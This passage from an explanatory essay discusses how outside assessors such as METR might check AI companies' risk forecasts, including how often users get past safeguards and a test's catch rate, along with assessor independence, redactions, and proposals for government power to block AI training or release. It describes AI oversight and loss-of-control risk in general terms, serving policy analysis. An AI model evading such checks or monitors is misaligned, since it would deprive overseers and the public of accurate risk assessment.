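Assessors could instead check the company's forecasts of more common events, such as how many times users will get past a safeguard in the next three months. If the company predicts 10 and the true number is 60, assessors have good reason to doubt its estimates of rarer dangers too. An accurate forecast would be weaker evidence that those estimates are right, since a company may understand everyday misuse well and still be wrong about loss of control.

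Outside reviewers have no special authority over values. METR, for example, can check that Anthropic stated how it values a death abroad and tried other figures, but METR's technical skill doesn't entitle it to choose the figure for everyone else.

Assessors may also depend on the company they assess. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block a critical report. Anthropic said when it announced METR's access that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Some redactions protect secrets, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But if the company removed a test's catch rate or the estimate of p, readers could not repeat the calculation. To make assessors more independent, researchers have proposed shared funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to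 publish critical findings. But few organisations have the skills and computers to do this work, which limits rotation.

An assessor can report a serious mistake, but someone else needs the power to act on it. Amodei would let the government block the training, internal use or release of an AI model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. He would still rather have the government decide than trust companies to weigh the benefits and risks of their own work on the public's behalf.
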